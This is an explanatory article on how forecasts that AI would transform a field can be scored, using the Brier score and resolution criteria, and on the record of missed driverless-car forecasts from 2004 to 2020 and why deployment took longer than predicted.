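# Forecasts that AI would soon transform a field: the record of driverless cars and other cases

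## What a forecast of transformation claims, and how it can be scored

People have forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) would do since the 1956 Dartmouth conference gave the field its name. The organisers proposed that ten researchers spend a summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, and expected "a significant advance" on at least one of them. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found the plan sensible by the standards of its day but very wrong. Later forecasters often narrowed the claim to a single field, predicting that AI would take over driving, reading medical scans or translation within a few years. Forecasts about driverless cars became the best-known failures. Some other forecasts were about right, and a few events happened long before the experts expected them.

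Forecasts that AI will soon transform a field often leave unclear what the forecaster meant. How often such forecasts are right, and in what way, depends heavily on that meaning.

### Four things a forecaster may mean

Suppose someone predicted in 2020 that "within five years, AI will do the bookkeeping of small firms." They could have meant any of four claims, which would score differently against the outcomes in an imagined 2025.

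| Meaning | The claim about bookkeeping | Invented outcome by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what an AI system can do in a test or demonstration | Given a month of receipts and bank statements, some system closes the accounts as accurately as a trained bookkeeper | True since 2023 |
| Deployment: the offering of a system for real use | A company sells such a system to paying firms | True since 2024 |
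| Adoption: the share of a field's work or users that a deployed system has reached | Most small firms use it | 6% do, mainly to sort receipts |
| Transformation: a large change in who does the work, how much of it gets done, or at what cost | Far fewer bookkeepers, or far lower fees | Jobs and fees about where they were in 2020 |

The forecaster can point to the 2023 test and claim success, while a bookkeeper who ignored the forecast and kept every client can call it nonsense, even though the two agree on all the facts.

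*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and notes that computer scientists usually forecast capability while economists forecast economic change. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

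Adoption should be scored separately, because a product can be on sale, and even popular, while doing little of a field's work. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a study of generative AI, which produces text and images. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used it, but that use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A forecast of mass adoption would be right if scored by users and wrong if scored by hours, so a forecast of adoption has to specify the measure as well as the date.

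The time these steps take varies widely. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first used electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite that lag but warn against assuming the same for AI, because software spreads through existing networks and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Fast growth in users doesn't show how soon employers will reorganise work around the tool, which was the slow step with electric motors.

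Experts may confuse feasibility with adoption even when told to consider only feasibility. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when the same would be true of every occupation. Both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. The gap is strange because an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for it, but they suggest that some respondents may have taken the question about occupations to be about adoption anyway.

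### Later than forecast, sooner than forecast

A predicted event can happen earlier or later than its forecast date. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that by 1970 Good had moved the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Both dates passed without the predicted event, which will be later than Good forecast if it happens at all.

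Forecasts can also predict that an advance will come later than it does, though this error gets less attention. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. A solution in the 2020s would come more than two decades before that date, but even odds by 2050 always left some chance of an earlier solution. One early result is therefore weaker evidence that forecasts are too late than several would be.

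When a forecast's deadline passes and the predicted event hasn't happened, observers know the forecast was too early but can't yet tell by how much, or whether the event will ever happen. If the event happens before the deadline, they can measure the error immediately.

A claim that AI is moving "faster than expected" is incomplete without a forecast to compare against, and forecasts vary with the year and the wording of the question. Respondents to a 2022 survey gave even odds that machines would master all tasks by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the date was 2047. If machines reached that point in 2050, they would be ten years early by the first survey and three years late by the second. Within the 2023 survey, researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put them 34 years away.

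When a forecast names an expected result, it can be tested, and the outcome is sometimes surprising. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) made of real software bugs. The best score was 72% when forecasters made their predictions, and many expected it to reach about 90% by the end of 2025. It ended the year around 80%, so AI had improved, but less than those forecasters expected.

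### Resolution criteria

Forecasters who want a clear verdict write down in advance the rules that will decide it, called resolution criteria. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts, asks writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define every term, think through borderline cases, and name a source for the answer, plus a fallback in case that source disappears. It also uses a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant could say definitely if the event happened. "Will AI transform accounting?" fails this test, while "Will the US government's count of bookkeepers for 2030 be at least 30% below its count for 2020?" comes much closer to passing.

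Much of the difficulty in scoring a forecast comes from ordinary words that can be read in more than one way. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, will "expand to London", which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger. Those events come months apart. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about cultured meat on restaurant menus. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regularly selling a dish, and an arbiter had to decide.

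Precise wording can also cause problems. A LessWrong post, *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, describes a betting market on US student-debt relief. The government granted the relief, but only relief by law or executive order counted under the market's rules, and many traders who had missed this detail lost money.

Precision has another drawback, which matters more for forecasts of transformation. The outcomes that are easiest to check are often poor stand-ins for what people care about. For example, a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" is decided by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the definition is so watered down that meeting it would reveal little about whether AI can replace professional workers. Metaculus handles large, vague subjects by asking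 several narrow questions about each. For the bookkeeping forecast, that would mean at least one question for each row of the table.

Most famous forecasts came with no such rules, so someone has to extract a checkable claim from them afterwards, and it matters who does it. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book. Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 correct by one count and 127 of 147 by another. Armstrong and colleagues split the book's predictions into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers. Only 42% of the volunteers' verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", even though the predictions were allowed two extra years to come true. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% impressive for such specific claims but were much less impressed by Kurzweil's self-assessment.

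They also warn that hindsight leads people to misremember their own forecasts as correct and to think that earlier forecasters should have known better. The defence is to score each forecast by its original wording and ignore the forecaster's later explanations.

### The Brier score

Resolution criteria settle whether an event happened. They don't settle how good a forecast was if the forecaster gave only a probability. For that the usual measure is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In the common modern form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a forecast with probability *p* scores

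(*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.9² = 0.81, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. Going from 60% to 90% therefore lowers the score by 0.15 when the event happens and raises it by 0.45 when it doesn't, so the higher forecast improves the average only for events that happen more than three times in four.

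Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. The algebra is short. If the true chance of an event is *c* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

*c*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *c*)*p*² = (*p* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*)

The forecaster has no control over the last term. The squared term before it is zero only when *p* equals *c*, so forecasters get their best expected score by giving their honest probability. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

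A score also needs a baseline for comparison. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19 on his original scale, which adds up the errors for rain and for no rain and so runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern range. Saying 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.42, so the forecaster had some skill. Forecasts about AI need the same check. Someone who gives a field a 5% chance of being transformed each year will score very well as long as no transformation happens, even if they know nothing about the field.

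The measure has two drawbacks for the history of AI forecasts. A forecaster gets the same score whether the event happens a month after the deadline or thirty years after. Also, most of the people whose forecasts became famous gave no probability, so the practical way to score them is to compare the date they named with the date each of the four claims came true, if it did.

### Why famous quotations are a biased sample

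Well-known forecasts about AI include many failures, partly because people tend to repeat the spectacular ones. Some of the best known are weaker evidence than they seem. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article, which also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong.

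Another pioneer, Herbert Simon, did write in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". He added in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs that call for flexibility, including some manual work and face-to-face service. Simon was forecasting what machines would be able to do, and expressly not the disappearance of human work. His forecast was still far too early, but quoting only the first line makes it sound like a forecast of transformation as well.

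Cautious forecasts from the same years get much less attention. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, also in 1960, passed on an estimate that people and computers would work as partners for about 15 years before machines could do much thinking alone, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the forecasts in a collection of individual AI predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. An average of such a collection mostly reflects the views of those groups.

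Forecasts by company executives are another problem, because executives have products to sell and share prices to support. A chief executive who names a launch date is also addressing customers and investors, and may not be willing to bet on that date. Sarma and colleagues raise similar concerns about surveys, which may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their own field, and about prediction markets, where people with a stake in AI companies may have reason to manipulate prices.

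News coverage adds to the effect. Philip Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that experts who want media attention do best to be strident. He had spent two decades tracking some 82,000 predictions by 284 experts, mostly about politics. According to a summary from Marquette University Law School, the only consistent predictor of accuracy was fame, and more famous experts were less accurate.

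Judging forecasters only by their famous successes can also lead people to trust the wrong ones. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, 2010) uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts to show that correctly calling an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a few signals predict them often and are occasionally right, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains. Tetlock found the same pattern among political experts. He told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that "hedgehogs", who reason from one big idea, made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted calls but were clearly less accurate on average than the more eclectic "foxes".

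Forecasting tournaments avoid these problems by fixing the list of questions before anyone knows the answers and then counting every one. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed one such set, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, in which 69 of 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Sets like this can give some evidence of how often forecasters are right, which quotations mostly can't provide.

They are still the main record for particular fields. Driving, radiology, translation, software, games and mathematics, and weather forecasting each have forecasts with a date, an identifiable forecaster, and an outcome that anyone can check at least partly by December 2026. Those conditions exclude vague enthusiasm and forecasts for dates as distant as 2040. Many of the remaining forecasts survive only because people kept quoting them, so the bias remains, and counting the failures among them would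 reveal little about how often forecasts fail in general. We can still compare what each forecaster claimed with what happened, and the record for driverless cars is the longest and best documented.

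## Driverless cars: what was forecast from 2004 to 2020

The first well-known mistaken forecast in this record was too pessimistic. In a 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers could hardly take over. The next year five vehicles drove themselves across 132 miles of desert, and by 2010 Google was testing cars on Californian roads. After that, most of the mistaken forecasts were too optimistic. For the rest of the decade executives named dates for driverless cars and missed them.

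### The left turn and the desert races

Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, restated the book's argument. A computer can take over a task, they wrote, when the information has a form that a computer can use and someone can write the processing down as rules. The rules can be deductive, as in checking a credit card number against a list of reservations, or inductive, meaning that they come from fitting a statistical model to past cases, as when software learns which mortgages tend to end in default. A truck driver turning left across traffic seemed to fail both conditions. Drivers take in the street, the pavement and the feel of the brake pedal all at once, and can't explain how they turn this into a decision. Levy and Murnane put the left turn in their hardest category, along with writing a legal brief.

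Levy and Murnane gave no date, and claimed only that tasks such as driving in traffic resisted rules "at least today". Later writers dropped the qualification. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, took the book to mean that driving in traffic could not be automated at all, and contrasted this with Google's cars. Naughton, in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, says Levy and Murnane believed that computers would fail at pattern recognition in general, although their 2005 paper describes software that already recognised spoken names. Levy and Murnane's actual mistake was narrower than these accounts suggest. They knew about neural networks, which learn from examples, and listed them among the ways to find inductive rules, but they thought such methods could not handle driving. The economist Daniel Susskind thinks economists who study automation task by task have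 often underestimated machines in this way, and points out that Levy and Murnane had already used the driving example in a 2003 paper with David Autor.

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran the desert races. Congress had set a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA offered prizes to speed up progress. The armed forces fell far short of the goal. The distances here come from DARPA's report to Congress, DARPA (2006). On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles attempted a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert, and the best of them covered about 7 miles. On 8 October 2005, 23 vehicles attempted a different route of 132 miles. Five finished, led by Stanford University's car at an average of 19.1 miles per hour. Four of the five finished within the ten-hour limit, and the fifth, a heavy truck, took nearly 13 hours. Most of the vehicles that didn't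 finish still went further than the best one had in 2004.

The result surprised some veteran roboticists, who had expected the challenge to stand for years, according to Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder* (2006). But it didn't yet refute Levy and Murnane, because neither race included a left turn across traffic. Officials closed the area around the 2005 route, and DARPA staff followed each vehicle with a switch that could stop it. The vehicles had to handle soft sand, tunnels and a narrow mountain pass with a sheer drop on one side. DARPA added moving traffic in its 2007 Urban Challenge, which was held on a closed course.

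Google then hired leading people from the winning teams and moved to public roads. In October 2010, the Associated Press' *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010) reported that the cars had driven 140,000 miles, always with a backup driver at the wheel. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) reported that they had driven only a little over 1,000 miles without human intervention, a figure that got less attention.

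Robohub's *Google' self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010) reported that Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, thought deployment was more than eight years away. This was a good forecast, as Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened driverless rides to the general public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020.

### The SAE levels

Many later forecasts turn on a scale of driving automation that the engineering body SAE, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, first published in 2014. It runs from 0 to 5:

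- **Level 0:** a human does all the driving.
- **Level 1:** the car helps with either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** the car handles both, but the driver has to keep watching the road.
- **Level 3:** the car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver has to take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the car needs no human driver, within set areas and conditions.
- **Level 5:** the car needs no human driver anywhere that a person could drive.

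The last step, from level 4 to level 5, is much bigger than it looks on the list. A taxi that serves only a few dry, well-mapped suburbs can be level 4, but a level 5 car would also have to drive through a snowstorm on a road it had no map of.

Forecasters often didn't say which kind of driverless car they meant. In March 2017, Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* collected dates from companies and experts, along with what each meant by "autonomous". Three of the forecasts gave different dates but could all have come true, because they described different capabilities. Toyota forecast 2020 for cars that could join a highway, change lanes and exit without the driver's input. Ford forecast 2021 for level 4 cars in the parts of big cities that the company could map in great detail. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at Duke University, forecast 2032 to 2047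 for a car that drives itself "under all conditions, period".

### The main forecasts and their outcomes

Most of the well-known forecasts come from a speech, an interview or a company's own text. Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012) quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin at the signing of California's driverless-car law. Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts* lists 26 forecasts with the date and source of each. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, has published a review of forecasts every January since 2019, and Brooks (2020) covers the most extravagant forecasts by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. The research firm Emerj quotes Dan Ammann, then head of General Motors' driverless-car company Cruise, on the delay. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project after Thrun, made his forecast in a TED talk.

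| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Due | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | "You can count on one hand" the years before people can experience driverless cars | 2017 | The public could not yet ride without a driver | Mountain View Voice |
| Andy Palmer, Nissan | August 2013 | Consumers can buy fully autonomous cars that drive in city traffic | 2020 | No such car on sale | Driverless Future |
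| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2014 | In "five or six years" people can sleep in the car until they arrive; regulators need two or three more | 2019–2020 | Teslas still needed an attentive driver | Driverless Future |
| Chris Urmson, Google | March 2015 | His son, aged 11, will not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Late 2019 | Families still needed licences | TED talk |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | September 2015 | Fully autonomous Teslas are ready; approval takes one to three more years | 2018 | Teslas still needed an attentive driver | Driverless Future |
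| Andrew Ng, Baidu | January 2016 | Large numbers of self-driving cars on the road, then mass production in full swing | 2019, then 2021 | Small fleets, many with safety drivers | Driverless Future |
| Ford | August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation" | 2021 | Ford never launched it | Quartz |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides in the US | 2021 | Humans drove nearly all of them | Quartz |
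| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | The drive did not take place | Quartz |
| General Motors | November 2017 | A driverless taxi service in big cities | 2019 | Cruise postponed it in mid-2019 | Emerj |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | One million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None | Brooks |

All eleven forecasts failed. Nissan, Ford and GM forecast that driverless cars would be deployed, while Ng and Zimmer forecast adoption, which is harder to achieve. In one blog post, Zimmer wrote that he expected most of Lyft's rides to be autonomous within five years, but also warned that the cars would at first drive slowly, avoid some weather and need particular roads and intersections. Cars with those limits could hardly have carried most of Lyft's passengers even if they had arrived on time.

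Musk's forecast of a coast-to-coast drive was only about what the technology could do. The drive needed one car, one trip and no customers, so slow regulators and reluctant buyers can't explain why it didn't happen. In 2014 and 2015, Musk had even allowed for regulators separately, by giving one date for the technology and a later one for approval, and the technology wasn't ready by the date he gave. His forecasts also got bolder with time. In 2014 he thought the technology was five or six years away, in 2015 about three, and by 2019 he expected a million robotaxis within about a year and a half.

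Some forecasts were overstated when others repeated them. In 2012, Brin said that Google employees would test the cars within a year and that the general public would get the technology "several years after that". He also said that the years until people could "experience" it could be counted on one hand. Driverless Future reported this as a plan to have cars on the market no later than 2018. Brin was wrong about public access either way, but a Google passenger with a safety driver in the front seat could arguably "experience" a self-driving car well before 2017.

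GM's record has a similar problem. VentureBeat's *Self-driving car timeline for 11 top automakers* sets a statement by GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, beside a rumour. Barra wrote that GM expected to be the first big carmaker to build fully autonomous vehicles in a mass-production plant, but gave no year. The rumour, from Reuters, was that GM would put thousands of self-driving cars into Lyft's service in 2018. It would be unfair to score Barra on the rumour, so the table uses the launch date that GM later gave investors.

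Ford's forecast was unusually specific. Its car would have no steering wheel or pedals, and MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* reported that it would start in ride-sharing fleets and package delivery. Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, expected sales to the public to take several years longer. Ford missed its forecast even for the limited launch in fleets and delivery.

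Urmson's line about his son was more of a pledge than a forecast, since he said that his team was committed to making it come true. He was far less definite a year later, when he told the 2016 South by Southwest festival that newspapers put driverless cars either three years away or thirty, and "honestly, it's a bit of both". He seems to have meant that the cars would reach easy places long before hard ones, which describes what followed better than any single date in the table.

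### Brooks's tally

In March 2017 Brooks took a snapshot of a web page of driverless-car forecasts, probably the one at Driverless Future, and made a slide of twenty of them for his talks. He has marked up the slide ever since. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that eighteen of the twenty had fallen due by the end of 2025 and that none had come true, on time or later.

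Brooks fixed the list in advance, as a forecasting tournament does, but it includes only what companies chose to announce. The eighteen failures also amount to fewer than eighteen independent pieces of evidence. If Driverless Future was the source, three of the forecasts came from Ford and two from Musk. Some of the speakers weren't making promises about their own companies. Volkswagen's head of digital strategy expected self-driving cars on the market by 2019 but didn't claim they would be Volkswagens, and a GM manager was describing what most of the industry believed.

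The verdict of "none" also depends on a strict definition of "self-driving". Brooks holds that in 2017 the term meant a car with nobody driving it from inside or from a distance. Waymo's cars have no driver on board but can get advice from a remote human when they are stuck, so Brooks puts them somewhat below level 4. The 2021 edition of SAE's standard, however, allows a level 4 car to get such advice as long as the car itself does the driving.

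The strict reading also helps Brooks, who had forecast that a full driverless taxi service would take until at least 2032. But he doesn't always insist on it. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he agrees to count services like Waymo's when judging his forecast that fifty big US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, which makes that forecast more likely to be judged wrong.

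A looser reading would probably change a few entries in the tally. The GM manager said in 2016 that most of the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and Waymo's public service around Phoenix opened in October 2020. The US transportation secretary said in 2015 that driverless cars would be in use all over the world within ten years, and by 2025 robotaxis were carrying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. A generous judge could count both forecasts as correct. The forecasts about a company's own product failed on any reading. They include BMW's self-driving electric car for 2021 and the taxis that the start-up nuTonomy planned for Singapore by 2018 and ten cities by 2020. Such forecasts make up much of the list, so the broad result doesn't depend on whether cars that use remote assistance count as driverless.

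### The sceptics, and the retreat of 2019 and 2020

Some people in the industry said at the time that the dates were wrong. Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars* quotes Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, warning in January 2017 that car and technology companies were "not even close" to level 5. Pratt was right, and nine years later Brooks still wrote that nobody claimed to have reached it. But the warning had little bearing on the forecasts above, because Ford and Lyft were planning for cars with restrictions, and someone could agree with Pratt and still expect robotaxis in 2021.

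Brooks's own forecasts, published on 1 January 2018, were more useful because they dealt with restricted services as well. He wrote them to counter what he saw as irrational exuberance, and gave most of them in the form "no earlier than":

| Event in the United States | No earlier than |
|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 (2022 in his 2020 reprint) |
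| Such services in 10 major cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area | 2032 |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 |

A forecast that something will happen no earlier than a given date is wrong only if it happens sooner, so anyone can protect such a forecast by naming a remote year. Only one of Brooks's driving forecasts also had a latest date. He expected a major city to reserve an area for driverless cars between 2027 and 2031. But many readers in 2018 thought his dates very pessimistic, and he gave separate forecasts for different stages, which let people check him on each one. The executives had mostly given one year for the arrival of driverless cars, without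 defining clearly what would count as arrival.

Companies began to back down in 2019, though not all of them did. That April, Jim Hackett, who had replaced Fields at Ford, told the Detroit Economic Club that the industry had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive. He kept the 2021 launch date but said the first uses would be narrow. A year later, Ford moved the launch to 2022. Musk forecast his million robotaxis the same month Hackett spoke.

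That summer Cruise gave up its plan to launch in 2019. Ammann said the company needed to drive many more test miles before its cars would perform well and safely enough for a driverless service in San Francisco. In November Daimler's new chief executive, Ola Källenius, announced a "reality check". He said that making the cars safe had proved harder than expected and that the company now doubted how much money they would earn. His predecessor had said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be on the market by 2025.

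Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, tweeted in 2015 that he expected the company's fleet to be driverless by 2030, with rides so cheap that car ownership would become obsolete. In December 2020 Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up that Urmson had co-founded after leaving Google, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. Waymo had opened its driverless service to the public two months earlier.

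## Why driverless cars took longer than forecast

By the mid-2010s, a self-driving car could complete an ordinary trip without a mistake. In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's test cars. It drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He told this story in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, to explain why he no longer trusts demonstrations.

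### The long tail

A short ride tests a car almost entirely on common situations. Once the car handles those well, most of its remaining failures come from many different rare situations, known as the long tail. A large fleet meets some rare situation every day, even though one driver may meet a particular one only once in ten years.

A driverless car that would crash once every 100 miles if nobody intervened would still complete about 90% of ten-mile trips without a crash, and would impress most of its passengers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers in 2013, or one in about 530,000 miles. The car would have to become more than 5,000 times as reliable to match them.

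Karpathy calls the work of making a system more reliable a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine cuts failures to a tenth. In his experience, every nine takes about the same amount of work. His team at Tesla added two or three nines in five years.

If Karpathy is right, his account helps explain why people close to the work misjudged it. If engineers cut a car's failures from one per mile to one per 100 miles, they have removed 99% of the failures and may feel that they have nearly finished. But getting from one crash per mile to the human rate takes nearly six tenfold cuts, and they have made only two. At Tesla's pace, the remaining cuts would take between six and nine years. This is only a rough estimate, because the starting point is invented and Karpathy was unsure of his own count. It is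 still about the right size, since Waymo opened its service to the public six years after his ride.

Nobody has shown that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, and later ones could well take more. A fleet has to drive ten times as far to encounter a failure that is ten times rarer, unless engineers can recreate the situation on a test track or in a simulator. A company can sell a product that fails once in a hundred uses if the failures do little harm, but Karpathy points out that failures in driving can injure people, so driverless cars need most of the nines before launch.

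Waymo's cars, by then in 15 American cities, were still running into situations they were not prepared to handle in August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). On 4 July, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of them in San Francisco's Presidio park. Some ran out of power and needed towing, and one drove over a lit firework with passengers on board, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, California ordered the cars off its freeways because of trouble at roadworks, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

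### Proof of safety

A company that has built a safe car still has to establish that it is safe, and measuring its death rate takes an enormous amount of driving because deaths are rare. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher.

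They began with the easiest case, in which the fleet kills nobody. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *F*, the fleet needs a run so long that a car with that rate would get through it without a death only 5% of the time:

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05

For a very small *F* this gives, almost exactly,

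*n* = −ln 0.05 / *F* = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Paddock said in April 2016 that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety (Fortune, 2016).

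The test is also hard to pass, even for a fleet safer than human drivers. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. With half the human death rate, its chance of none would still be only about 22%. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive if some deaths did occur. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that cars with a death rate 20% below the human one were safer, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars 500 years. If the death rate were only 5% lower, the fleet would need to drive 215 billion miles.

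Injuries and crashes give an answer much sooner because they are more common. The distance in the formula shrinks in proportion as the rate rises:

| What the fleet has to avoid | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, for 95% confidence | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
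| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

However, a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths. Driverless cars may avoid most of the minor collisions that human drivers have but still fail in some rare way that kills people, so the usual ratio of injuries to deaths may not hold for them.

Simulation also shortens the wait, because engineers can take a situation that a car meets once in a million miles and run it thousands of times in a day, with the pedestrian a little faster or the road a little wetter. But they can simulate only what they have recorded or thought of, and they can't learn from a simulator how often each situation comes up on real streets. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, scenario tests and small pilot services, but warned that some uncertainty would remain when the public started to ride.

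No law required companies to drive RAND's 275 million miles before opening to the public. In February 2026 Waymo was reporting results from its first 127 million driverless miles, so it must have opened its public service in 2020 with far fewer than 275 million. The lack of proof that the cars were safe slowed companies mainly by giving careful ones a reason to start small. This problem also eased as fleets grew, since a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's was by early 2026, covers 275 million miles in about 16 months.

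### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

Companies could launch before their software could handle every rare situation, because a car that is unsure what to do can get guidance from a distant human. Waymo described its system in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The driving software sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle with no obvious way round. It keeps driving while it waits and often resolves the problem before the human agent replies. The agent usually responds within seconds by suggesting a path or answering a question, and the software can accept or reject the advice. Other requests are as simple as whether a passenger has left the car clean.

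Waymo's agents don't steer or brake the cars or watch them continuously, and signal delays would make it hard for them to prevent a collision. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 11 feet before an agent abroad sees the picture. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a stuck car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

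Karpathy suspects that people are more involved than passengers realise, and told Patel that companies have in a sense only moved the driver out of sight. He said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. But in February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, too few to have been driving all the cars in use, even if many were parked.

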